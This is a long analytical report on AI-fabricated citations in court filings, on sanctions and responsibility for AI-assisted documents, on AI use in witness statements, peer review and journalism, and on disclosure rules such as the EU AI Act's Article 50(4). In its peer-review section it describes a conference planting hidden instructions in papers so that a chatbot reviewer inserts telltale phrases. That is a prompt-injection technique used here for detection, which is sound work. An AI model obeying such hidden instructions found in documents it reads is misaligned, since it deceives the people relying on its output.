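Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks reports that more than 800 involve lawyers, while most involve people representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a smaller British collection, is weighted more heavily towards people without a lawyer. It provisionally attributes 64% of its entries to them and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear.

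Neither collection records how many filings each group made, so these shares do not show that lawyers are more careful. Lee also includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on fabricated material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. His total leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, the parties dealt with privately or a judge ignored. It also misses many decisions that courts never publish, and its coverage is best for the United States, where records are easier to get. Opposing lawyers often find the errors, but this check fails when they make the same mistake. FindLaw reports that both sides in a dispute involving the City of Aberdeen cited nonexistent cases in their filings.

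Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. His count also seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth quarter by late November, though that figure covers less than eight weeks and he may find more. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

A model that invents fewer cases does not necessarily make fewer errors. Hicks describes recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on overturned decisions, dropped good arguments or conceded points they should have contested. Searching for the case name would not reveal any of these errors.

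The lawyers in the database mostly work alone or in small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public bodies involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. These shares are less striking than they seem, because most American law firms are small. But she points out that these lawyers have heavy caseloads and little support, which makes AI tools more tempting and leaves nobody else to check the output.

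### Owning up

How lawyers respond to an error can matter as much as the error itself. In a Delaware federal case in 2026, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two and spared him, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

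The judge found that he had broken the rules too but spared him the fine, perhaps because a lawyer who already accepts the duty needs less deterring. The Kansas court reasoned similarly when it fined its local lawyer $1,000. He had admitted his duty and voluntarily stopped acting as local counsel for out-of-state lawyers for a year. The two colleagues who had not read the briefs showed no remorse and paid three times as much.

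In August 2026, another Delaware federal judge, Choe-Groves, imposed no sanction in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*. A lawyer had used AI to draft a brief, skipped a page while editing and so argued for the wrong meaning of a patent term. He found the mistake himself, told the other side and helped correct the record. Choe-Groves contrasted him with a lawyer in *Mata* who, by her account, had stood by fake opinions after the court questioned them.

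A half-hearted correction makes things worse. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026), a judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, described a lawyer who responded to a complaint about invented quotations by deleting the quotation marks but leaving in the false descriptions of the cases. He also blamed the failure on a paralegal's review, and Will replied that a lawyer cannot discharge the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She later ordered him to pay $2,500, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

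Leniency towards people who admit errors gives lawyers a reason to report them early, which saves everyone else time. Leniency would not be worthwhile if lawyers came to see an apology as an easy alternative to checking. Choe-Groves guarded against that by warning that further AI mistakes in the case might bring sanctions.

### A prosecutor's imaginary case

The English case *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, decided by the High Court in October 2026, shows how someone can owe an explanation without facing a penalty. A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written reasons cited a nonexistent 2024 case, *R v J*, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the problem only after the CPS disclosed the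 record in October, more than five months after the decision (Bot Mutiny, *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution*, 2026).

*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that a prosecutor who had cited a nonexistent case, *R v J*, said she had meant a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers argued that the principles she had drawn from *R v J* were not in that decision either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference, because they had found nothing wrong with the disputed principles. According to Rose, they did not explain how the false citation arose or indicate that they would take further action.

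The judgment does not mention AI. Bot Mutiny reports that the *Guardian* understands the citation came from an AI summary in an internet search. The CPS said only that the error came from online legal research. It said it had held an internal review and told staff to cite cases from trusted legal sources. Rose notes that the CPS had already admitted putting AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal.

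The court's answer makes sense for a challenge to the decision, because quashing a sound decision over a bad footnote would help nobody. But it doesn't address the prosecutor's conduct. A private lawyer in Kansas paid $3,000 for not reading a brief, while the CPS, whose decisions can put a child on trial, faced no reported penalty. Taxpayers would bear most of a fine on a public body, so a full public explanation may be more useful. The prosecutor's statement did not give the boy's lawyers one.

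### Rules that require checking

American lawyers already have to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing, so a rule telling them to verify AI citations may seem redundant. The Kansas court made the same point when it held that the drafter had broken the rule by failing to understand the tool and to check its output, not merely by using AI.

Specific rules are more useful for people without lawyers, who may never have heard of Rule 11. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a Delaware magistrate judge who ordered a self-represented plaintiff to swear to the accuracy of any AI-created content in future filings, but did not sanction him. In *Laud Essandoh v. Capital One Bank NA* (2026), a federal court in Texas similarly imposed certification requirements after a self-represented litigant admitted that AI had caused the errors in his part of a report. Both courts also required each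 litigant to declare his AI use, which is a separate duty from checking the content.

A rule should also define what counts as checking. Looking up a case shows that it exists, but someone has to read the decision to know whether it supports the argument, and run a different search to find out whether a later court has overturned it. The lawyer who deleted the quotation marks had apparently removed the most visible defect but left the misstatements of law.

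*Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (2026) proposes clarifying what counts as a reasonable inquiry into AI output and ending the "safe harbor" for invented authorities. The safe harbor normally gives lawyers 21 days to withdraw a filing after an opponent threatens to seek sanctions. Ending it would make penalties more likely but would also weaken the incentive to withdraw a bad brief quickly.

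The article also proposes that judges acting on their own initiative should not have to find bad faith before sanctioning a lawyer. Federal appeals courts currently disagree about this, so a careless lawyer could be sanctioned in Kansas but not in New York. Its last proposal would give judges more freedom to compensate the other side. The Kansas court could not award legal fees because it had started the sanctions process itself, even though the opponent had found the fake citations.

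### Do the penalties deter?

The Kansas court found that most comparable cases ended in penalties of $500 to $31,000. Some judges also impose non-monetary penalties. Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Ohio held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline.

Most people who file fabricated material face lighter consequences. The 50 most recent decisions in a January 2026 version of Charlotin's database include 21 warnings and only five fines or orders to pay costs. Judges warned 16 of the 28 people representing themselves but 5 of the 22 lawyers. Some of the other lawyers faced referral to a professional body or had to explain themselves, and several had no recorded outcome.

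A lawyer who thinks only about money will skip the check if

$$s > qF$$

where *s* is the value of the time saved, *q* is the chance that an unchecked brief leads to a penalty and *F* is the cost of that penalty. If checking takes two hours at $300 an hour and the fine is $5,000, skipping the check pays unless *q* is above 12%. For most briefs it is surely far lower. The damage to a lawyer's reputation may raise *F* a great deal, particularly for one whose name appears in the national press, but few cases get that much attention.

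Better models make this problem worse in one respect. As they invent fewer cases, *q* falls and so does the reward for checking, even though each remaining error can do as much harm as before.

The database gives no clear evidence of deterrence. About 1,390 of its 2,334 cases date from 2026, after three years of fines and press coverage. The decline during 2026 could reflect lawyers learning from others' embarrassment, but Charlotin's explanation that the tools got better fits equally well. Fines can't deter people who don't know that chatbots invent cases, and many people who represent themselves probably don't know this.

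Making detection more certain would probably work better than raising fines. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's guide, offers software that checks the citations in a brief against more than 18 million. Courts could run similar software on every filing and return any with citations it cannot find. They would need to allow for real cases missing from the database, and the software would not catch real cases that a brief misdescribes. But it would catch many invented cases before an opponent had to search for them.

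### Consultants and judges

Outside court, a document may have no signature, and there may be no judge to penalise its errors. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed references to academic works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

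Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025 and disclosed in it that it had used GPT-4o through the department's account. It also repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

If more than a dozen references can be removed from a report without affecting its conclusions, they probably did little to support them. Deloitte paid part of the cost and taxpayers paid the rest. The firm's name on the cover made it clear whom to ask for a refund, but no individual had to explain in public how the references got in, whereas each of the Kansas lawyers did.

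Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025, federal judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out false quotations or other serious errors in them. Wingate's order had temporarily blocked a state law. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual review and that they had since tightened their procedures.

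The judges corrected their orders and explained what had happened, but neither paid a fine. Their explanations resemble the Delaware lawyer's defence that a paralegal had missed the errors, which Will rejected. There are good reasons not to let litigants seek fines against judges, who might then worry about angering powerful parties. But judges have at least as much reason as lawyers to check their documents, because an order binds people immediately, while a brief is only a request. Choe-Groves quotes an appeals court that acknowledged missteps by everyone "from junior members of the bar to judges themselves".

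### When the signer takes the blame for a system

People are bad at reviewing AI text, which is a serious objection to relying on signatures. In experiments, writers left most AI paragraphs unedited, even when the text misrepresented them. A reviewer who has found 199 good citations in a row will probably check the next one less carefully. In the English prosecution, a second, more senior official confirmed the decision, apparently without noticing that its main authority did not exist.

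If review often fails, requiring a signature may do more to allocate blame than to prevent errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly protects the company that designed the system. The caseworker with 24 reports a day is a good example, because the employer gets the extra output and the caseworker's name is on the mistakes.

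The objection is right about reading through a document for anything odd, but it is much weaker against specific checks. The local lawyer in Kansas read every word and missed the errors. Typing the case names into a database would have exposed the one case that did not exist, and searching the real decisions for the quoted words would have exposed the invented quotations. Anyone can do these checks reliably, even when tired. Checking whether a long report draws the right conclusion from its evidence is harder, so a signature on a report like Deloitte's gives weaker assurance than one on a list of citations.

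Somebody also has to check the sources, and nobody would have a clear reason to do so if the signer did not have to answer for the document. A model's developer does not know the facts of a particular case, and a manager may not know the law. The crumple-zone problem arises when responsibility stops with the signer, but others can be held responsible too. The Kansas court divided the penalties among five people according to what each had done and ordered the lead lawyer to change how his firm worked.

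### What employers and vendors owe

An employer that wants staff to sign AI-assisted documents owes them enough time to check, access to reliable sources and the right to refuse without punishment. Banning AI does not replace these duties. The lead lawyer's firm in Kansas had a ban, but it did not cover the outside lawyer who wrote the brief, and the court found no sign of training or enforcement. The American Bar Association's guidance, which the court quoted, requires managers to set clear policies and supervisors to make sure staff know what the tools can and cannot do.

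Training doesn't always help, though. Will noted that Delaware's rules make a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances, and ordered the firm to justify itself. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer who had deleted the quotation marks chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him but did not penalise the firm. That seems fair if the firm did all it reasonably could. But employers may learn to collect policies and attendance records as a defence without changing the workload.

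Vendors have a stronger duty when they sell a tool for the task it fails at. A lawyer who pays for a legal research service expects the cases it cites to be real, whereas few people would expect a general chatbot to be a law library. Pfefferkorn found that 34 of the 114 cases named an AI tool, with ChatGPT appearing in 18 and Westlaw's legal research tools in six. She also describes a study by Stanford colleagues that found high rates of invented material in legal tools, despite companies' claims to have avoided or eliminated it. Those products have since improved, but as she argues, vendors still should not promise in their marketing what they withdraw in their disclaimers.

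Courts have not settled how far a lawyer may rely on a legal research tool. According to Charlotin's summary of *Gharavi v. Google*, a California court declined to impose sanctions over a non-existent case because the error came from relying on Bloomberg Law and was neither reckless nor in bad faith. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that in the same month a federal judge in Pennsylvania imposed a $4,000 sanction for eight fake citations from what the judge called one of the "most premier" research tools. One bad citation from a trusted service is easier to excuse than eight, but both courts considered sanctions only against the lawyer.

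Vendors could be required to link every citation to the original text, warn customers when a quotation does not match its source, and tell them promptly about known faults. They could also be required to pay part of the loss when a product sold as reliable invents a case. Lawyers might then check less because they expect the vendor to cover their losses, so it would make sense to reduce the payment when the customer skipped an obvious check.

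Employers often have evidence of whether their staff had time to check documents. A manager who has seen company logs of people approving 30-page reports in four minutes cannot credibly blame the person who signed.

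## Documents that must carry a person's own judgement or words

An English police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot chatbot the transcript of an interview with a victim of violence and asked it to write a victim personal statement (VPS), in which a victim tells the court how a crime affected them. The officer told Copilot that the statement had to fit the higher harm category in the sentencing guideline and that the goal was "the most tear-jerking VPS to make a judge or reader weep" (Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*).

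The offender, Jerome Gibson, received 44 months in prison and sought to appeal, partly because of the statement. In *R v Gibson* (2026), the Court of Appeal called the officer's use of AI "deplorable". It said that "no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement" like this, and that nobody should rely on one in a criminal case. But it rejected this ground of appeal, because the sentencing judge had recognised the statement as advocacy and used only two facts from it: Gibson had worn a balaclava, and the victim feared he meant to kill her. She had said both in her interview.

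The officer has left frontline duties and is under investigation over this and other cases. The *Guardian* reported the case in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) counts it among at least 25 cases that year in which published judgments revealed undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. By then, police forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements, according to Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026).

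A judge reads a victim's statement partly to learn how badly the crime affected the victim. This statement could not serve that purpose, even if every sentence in it was true, because the strength of its language came from an officer's request for tears.

### Correct documents and personal ones

Some documents only need correct contents and someone to answer for them. A personal document must also convey what a particular person experienced, thinks or is committing to. A document is personal if a reader who discovered that someone else supplied the content would have lost something they needed, even if all of it were true.

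| Document | What the reader needs from the named person | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Witness statement | What they saw, heard or felt, and how sure they are | Personal, often down to the wording |
| Peer review | A specialist's verdict on the work | Personal, though a list of errors need only be correct |
| Reference letter | An honest opinion from someone who knows the candidate | Personal, apart from dates and job titles |
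| Opinion column | The columnist's own view | Mostly personal |
| Apology | Recognition of the wrong and responsibility for it | Personal |
| Weather report | Only that someone answers for it | Correct |

Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella wants the forecast to be right and loses nothing if a model wrote it.

A reference letter combines the two kinds. A model can safely write that someone worked at a firm from 2021 to 2024. But suppose a manager's notes say "careful, quiet, sometimes late" and the model produces a paragraph about a meticulous and thoughtful colleague. Each phrase may be defensible, but the new employer won't learn that the person was sometimes late, or that the manager had only two good things to say.

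The words of an apology matter less than whether the person means them. Someone who tells a model what they did and why it was wrong, then sends a tidied version, has apologised, but someone who only types "write an apology to my sister" has skipped acknowledging the wrong, even if she likes the result. Sincerity matters less in a railway's apology for a late train, since few passengers care whether anybody feels remorse.

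Opinion columns are the most debatable case. An argument for rent control is equally good whoever makes it, so a reader who only wants good arguments loses nothing if a model supplies them. Other readers follow a columnist because they trust her judgement about which arguments matter. Others read a minister's column to learn what he is committing himself to, and a speechwriter can draft it as long as the minister means what it says.

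Wording matters most in a witness statement, because a witness's "I think" is part of the evidence. It matters less in a peer review, since a journal that has one translated from German still gets the reviewer's judgement.

### What English courts want from witnesses

English civil courts want statements in the witness's own words where practicable, but the witness doesn't have to type them. Police officers and lawyers often write down what a witness tells them. Dolan and Hill consider this proper if the statement accurately reflects the witness's own, uninfluenced evidence and the witness reads it, or hears it read, before signing. People abused this arrangement long before chatbots. In *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), a judge criticised a witness statement for containing argument and commentary that belonged in a lawyer's submissions.

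Even light use of AI can make a court cautious about a person's evidence, as happened in *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), a dispute between two brothers over how to lay their father's body to rest. One brother and his ex-wife had put their draft statements through ChatGPT, which they said had not added, removed or rearranged any words. The judge could not check this because the court did not have the drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the statements called ChatGPT a "digital assistant", and that the judge could not rule out that ChatGPT had contributed that phrase too.

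The Civil Justice Council advises on civil procedure in England and Wales. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), suggested that lawyers declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. Using spelling and grammar checks, transcription or accessibility software would not count as generating content.

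The final report, published in October 2026, recommends that witnesses make the declaration themselves, confirming that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the working group wanted the rule to cover the result of using AI, whatever the tool. Expert witnesses could use AI for substantive content if they explained that use in enough detail for others to test their evidence. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to put these recommendations into effect.

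Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* describes a different approach to lawyers' own documents. The report recommends no general duty to declare AI use in statements of case or written legal arguments, because lawyers already answer for their accuracy. This is close to the distinction between documents that must be correct and documents that must carry a person's own judgement or words.

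The final wording for witnesses has the right aim, because some rephrasing is harmless and some changes the evidence. But it asks witnesses to rule out an influence they may not have noticed, like the people who wrote with a biased assistant. A witness can reliably say whether they pasted a statement into a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot influenced its substance. Lawyers are also unsure what "influencing" covers, and Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that it might include routine preparation and research. It would be easier to ask witnesses what they used the tool for and have them keep their first draft, which would probably have settled the question in *Godwin*.

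AI can also influence a witness who doesn't use it to write anything. In *R v FGD* (2026), a prosecution witness had used AI to generate questions challenging their account, along with suggested answers. Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to prohibited coaching* reports that the court confirmed such preparation can break the rules on witness coaching, although it overturned an order halting the case. A witness who rehearses a model's answers may repeat them in court even if their written statement contains no AI text.

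Transcription is not always as neutral as the Council's exemption implies. A tool that summarises a conversation is very different from one that records every word. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that social workers' use of AI transcription tools is affecting the integrity of written documents.

Cross-examination reduces the need for special rules when a witness appears and remembers events well enough to correct the text. But a witness who has read a confident version several times may come to remember it that way, and many disputes end before anyone gives evidence. Similarly, if a victim reads Copilot's statement and says that it describes exactly how she feels, the court still doesn't know how she would have put it unprompted. The English rules on trial statements discourage leading questions for much the same reason.

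### Peer reviews written by models

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, received about 75,000 reviews for its 2026 meeting. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an estimate by Pangram that AI generated 21% of them. They compared about 9,000 human reviews with 9,000 AI reviews of the same papers, so differences between the papers cannot explain the results.

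The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The difference is 0.30 points, or about 7%, although the paper's abstract describes the AI scores as "a full point higher".

More strikingly, human and AI reviews emphasised different criteria. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to mention clarity as a weakness and 32% more likely to comment on a paper's relevance. AI reviews were 136% more likely to include comments on reproducibility and 84% more likely to include comments on scalability. Reproducibility is worth checking, and human reviewers may well neglect it. But it got this extra attention because thousands of reviewers separately handed their judgement to similar models, not because the conference had decided it should.

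Some of the difference may come from the people who use AI. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI-modified text was more common in reviews whose writers reported low confidence. Less confident reviewers might score papers more generously even without AI, though this is a less plausible explanation for the sudden interest in scalability.

AI reviews also seem to be less useful for choosing papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined 8,015 ICLR papers that had at least one human review and one AI review. When an accepted paper and a rejected one are picked at random, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This is imperfect evidence of quality, because the people making the final decisions read the reviews and may have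 discounted those that looked generated. Some reviews did look generated to authors, who accused 58 of being AI-written. Pangram classed 50 of those as entirely AI-generated.

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning barred some reviewers from using AI and hid instructions in the papers that would make a chatbot put particular phrases in its review. It then rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule. This method avoids much of the uncertainty of ordinary AI detection, but reviewers who know about it can remove the hidden text.

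ICLR had earlier tested a way to use AI without replacing the reviewer. In a randomised trial at its 2025 conference, a model gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received it updated their reviews. They could act on feedback that a comment was vague and still judge the paper themselves.

AAAI-26, another large AI conference, commissioned its own AI reviews and labelled them as such. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses in which people preferred these reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer, but the result is plausible because finding a mistake in a proof does not require a particular person's judgement. Labelled AI reviews give a conference extra information, but when a specialist submits an AI review as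 their own, the conference is missing an opinion it thinks it has received.

### News, opinion and a summer reading list

Newspapers publish some articles that must carry a person's own judgement or words and others that need not, often on the same page. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* used Pangram to check 186,000 articles published by about 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025. Roughly 9% were partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was higher in small local papers and on topics such as weather, where it matters little who wrote the article.

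The same audit found that opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as the same papers' news articles, although the rate for news articles was low. The distinction would recommend the reverse. Many of the flagged pieces were by prominent public figures, some of whom might otherwise have used a ghostwriter. A detector cannot show whether a senator explained her position to a model or asked it what to think, though readers are deprived of her opinion only in the second case.

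In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a syndicated summer reading list that a freelance writer had produced with AI. Ten of its fifteen books did not exist. A reading list implies that somebody has read the books and thinks they are worth the reader's time. Most of the mockery was about the invented titles, but if an editor had replaced them with real books, the list would still have failed, because nobody had recommended the books on it.

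### Help for people who struggle to write

Strict rules requiring people to use their own words can harm the people they are meant to protect. A witness who left school at 14, has a disability that makes writing difficult or thinks in Polish may leave out much of what they saw if they have to write in English unaided. With help, their statement may be closer to what they mean. People with lawyers already get this help, so a rule that lets a solicitor draft a statement but forbids the use of a chatbot favours people who can afford a solicitor.

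Readers also judge people by how they write. A judge may trust a witness less because of bad spelling, even though the spelling is not evidence about the events, so correcting it can make the judgement fairer.

England's most senior judge, the Lady Chief Justice, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that AI can really help people without lawyers. CMS quotes her as saying that many judges find these people's AI-assisted submissions easier to digest. The president of the Law Society, Brett Dixon, was less positive, and told the *Guardian* about three pages from a lawyer becoming "a rambling 60 pages" from an AI. Both were talking about legal arguments and case documents, where it matters little whose phrasing the judge reads. The argument that AI helps people without lawyers is harder to apply to testimony, because a model that makes a hesitant witness fluent may also make them sound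 certain.

A statement remains personal if help with writing it removes flaws the reader should ignore, such as bad spelling, and preserves what the reader needs, such as the writer's doubts. What help is acceptable therefore depends on the document.

| Kind of help | Witness statement | Review, reference or column |
|---|---|---|
| Taking dictation | Yes, if the witness checks the transcript | Yes |
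| Correcting spelling | Yes | Yes |
| Translating | Yes, if others can check the original | Yes, if the verdict survives |
| Asking open questions | Yes, if they do not suggest an answer | Yes |
| Rewording for clarity | Risky, because doubt and emphasis are evidence | Yes, if the writer checks the changes |
| Suggesting points to make | No | Only once the writer has formed a view |
| Making it more persuasive | No | For a column, but not for a review or reference |

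Translation is easier to defend than rewording because the original remains available. The Council's interim report considered allowing machine translation of witness statements if the tool was named, so that the other side could run the same check. The court can compare a reworded statement with the original only if the witness has kept the first version.

Suggestions are the hardest kind of help to assess. A man who spoke more quickly by using a model trained on his own messages was still the author of what he said. If he had to testify about a crime, the model's suggestions could work like leading questions. He might reasonably use software that completes words he has started, but not software that proposes what happened next.

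For reviews and columns, there is some evidence that asking AI for advice is safer than asking it for text. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment on money and happiness, people who used the model lightly, mostly for information or advice, wrote essays much like those of people without AI and felt just as strongly that the essays were in their own voice. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

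A court could reasonably give a witness more latitude to use AI if they need it. The judge in *Godwin* remarked that the two witnesses were sophisticated people with "no good reason" to use ChatGPT, which suggests that a good reason might have counted, though the judge did not decide the point. A witness who struggles to write could dictate an account in their own language, keep the recording, and have software transcribe and translate it. Someone could then read the statement back so that the witness can correct it before signing, as police officers already do with statements they take by phone.

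The victim in Gibson's case could have had this kind of help too. Copilot could have found the passages in her interview about how the violence had affected her, and she could have chosen which ones she wanted the judge to read and added anything they left out.

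## What writers disclose about AI use, and how readers respond

The two witnesses in *Godwin* told the court that they had used ChatGPT, and the judge became more cautious about their evidence. If they had said nothing, the judge might never have found out. Anyone who writes with AI must similarly choose whether to disclose it, and experiments suggest that writers who do often lose some of their readers' trust.

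Disclosure is a writer's own statement that they used AI, or their account of how they used it. It differs from exposure, in which somebody else reveals the use, and from a record that software keeps automatically. Disclosing AI use doesn't make it permitted or show that anyone checked the result.

### The argument for disclosure

Readers rely on beliefs about where a text came from. Someone reading a safety report on a bridge assumes that an engineer thought about the bridge, and an employer reading a reference assumes that the manager remembers the candidate. AI use can make these beliefs false. Writers who know that it has, and could correct the belief with a sentence, should disclose their AI use.

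This doesn't require writers to disclose everything. Hardly any reader cares whether a writer can spell, so using a spellchecker misleads nobody, except perhaps in a language exam.

The case for disclosing AI translation is less clear. Readers of a chemistry paper rarely mind which language the chemist thinks in, but a model might translate "may cause" as "causes", and readers who know the paper is a translation can check the original before relying on it. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). Translating a paper scored 3.31, more than any other writing task. They warn that disclosing a translation may reveal that the author is not a native speaker, which could bias reviewers. They suggest hiding such disclosures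 during peer review, which would protect the author and still inform later readers.

Drafting parts of a paper scored just under 3, although full drafting ought to be the easiest case, because readers assume that the named specialists worked out what to say. The computer scientists gave 4.02 to generating artificial data and 3.54 to proposing hypotheses, so they seem to have cared more about the research than the prose. Scores also rose by about half a point when AI did most of the work and the author checked it loosely, and fell by nearly as much when the author supervised closely. That fits the argument, since readers are more badly mistaken if they are wrong about who did the thinking than about who chose the words.

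The opposing view, that readers of an accurate text lose nothing by not knowing how the writer produced it, is right about storm forecasts but wrong about apologies and opinion columns, whose readers want a particular person's judgement. Even with factual texts, readers can seldom check the accuracy, so they use the text's origin as a clue. Someone who knows that a chatbot compiled a list of references has a reason to look them up. Origin becomes a less reliable clue as models improve, though, and a current model may well make fewer mistakes than a tired consultant.

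A deeper problem is that the argument depends on what readers assume, which can change. If everyone comes to expect AI in office emails, not disclosing it will mislead nobody, and the writers with something to disclose will be those who didn't use it.

Writers are also poor judges of what readers want to know. Fang and colleagues found that readers considered disclosure more necessary than writers did. When a writer had let AI take the lead instead of steering it, readers thought disclosure more necessary, while writers thought it less necessary. A rule that lets writers decide whether to disclose is therefore likely to fail in some of the cases that matter most to readers.

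### Rules on declaring AI use

Publishers broadly agree that authors should disclose relevant AI use, but they differ on which uses count and how much detail to give. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) surveys many of their policies. The table compares three of the research rules it describes with the court and EU rules.

| Rule | When the writer must disclose | What the writer must state |
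|---|---|---|
| ACM, a computing society | AI created some of the content | No fixed details |
| IEEE's robotics society | AI generated some of the content | The system, the sections affected and the level of use |
| CNPq, Brazil's research funder | Any use of generative AI, at any stage of the research | The tool and its purpose |
| Orders by two American courts | A litigant who has already filed faulty AI material uses AI again | That he used AI |
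| English proposal for trial witnesses | Always | That AI did not generate or influence the substance |
| Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act | AI generated or altered a published text on a matter of public interest, unless the text is exempt | That AI generated or altered it |

ACM's policy is the most influential in computer science, since 21 of the 65 leading conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi checked link to, mention or quote it. It includes a sample statement that ChatGPT generated "text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." An author could comply by pasting this in, yet tell readers almost nothing about the paper. Only 35 of the 65 conferences had any disclosure rule, and the main societies have barely changed their rules since early 2023.

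The court orders are narrower than the English proposal, which would cover every trial witness. Judges imposed the orders on individuals after something had gone wrong.

University rules differ between research and coursework. Under Harvard's research guidance, as Xexéo describes it, researchers should consult publishers' rules and disclose AI use when those rules require it. In coursework, permission to use AI varies from course to course, so a student who truthfully declares that AI wrote the outline may be confessing to misconduct. Teachers who want honest declarations first need to decide which uses they will allow and tell students.

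### Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act

The EU rule has the widest reach. It covers people and organisations that use AI professionally to generate or alter text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest", and requires them to disclose this. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt.

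The duty to disclose AI text has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 50*, a consolidated text from July 2026, marks only paragraph 7, on codes of practice, as amended, so the wording of the duty is unchanged. Developers of AI systems already on the market got until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this grace period did not extend to people publishing AI text. Those people can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

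How much the rule requires depends on what counts as review. The European Commission (2026) sets fact-checking as the minimum in its July guidelines. A spelling check or quick approval does not count, and the exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. A newspaper must label an AI summary of its report on a town council's decision unless an editor has properly reviewed the summary. A self-published AI-generated book about climate change that nobody has reviewed must also carry a label. AI-generated fantasy novels need no label under this rule, and neither do translated articles that a person has reviewed.

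The exemption at least partly puts the opposing view into law, because it lets publishers check a text and take responsibility for it instead of disclosing AI use to readers. This is sensible for a storm warning but works badly for opinion columns, which the guidelines do not exclude. If a chatbot wrote a minister's entire column and an editor checked the facts, the newspaper could publish it unlabelled, although readers wanted to know what the minister thinks. Readers also can't tell an unlabelled human article from a reviewed AI one, so they can infer from a missing label only that somebody should have checked the article.

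### From yes or no to six facets

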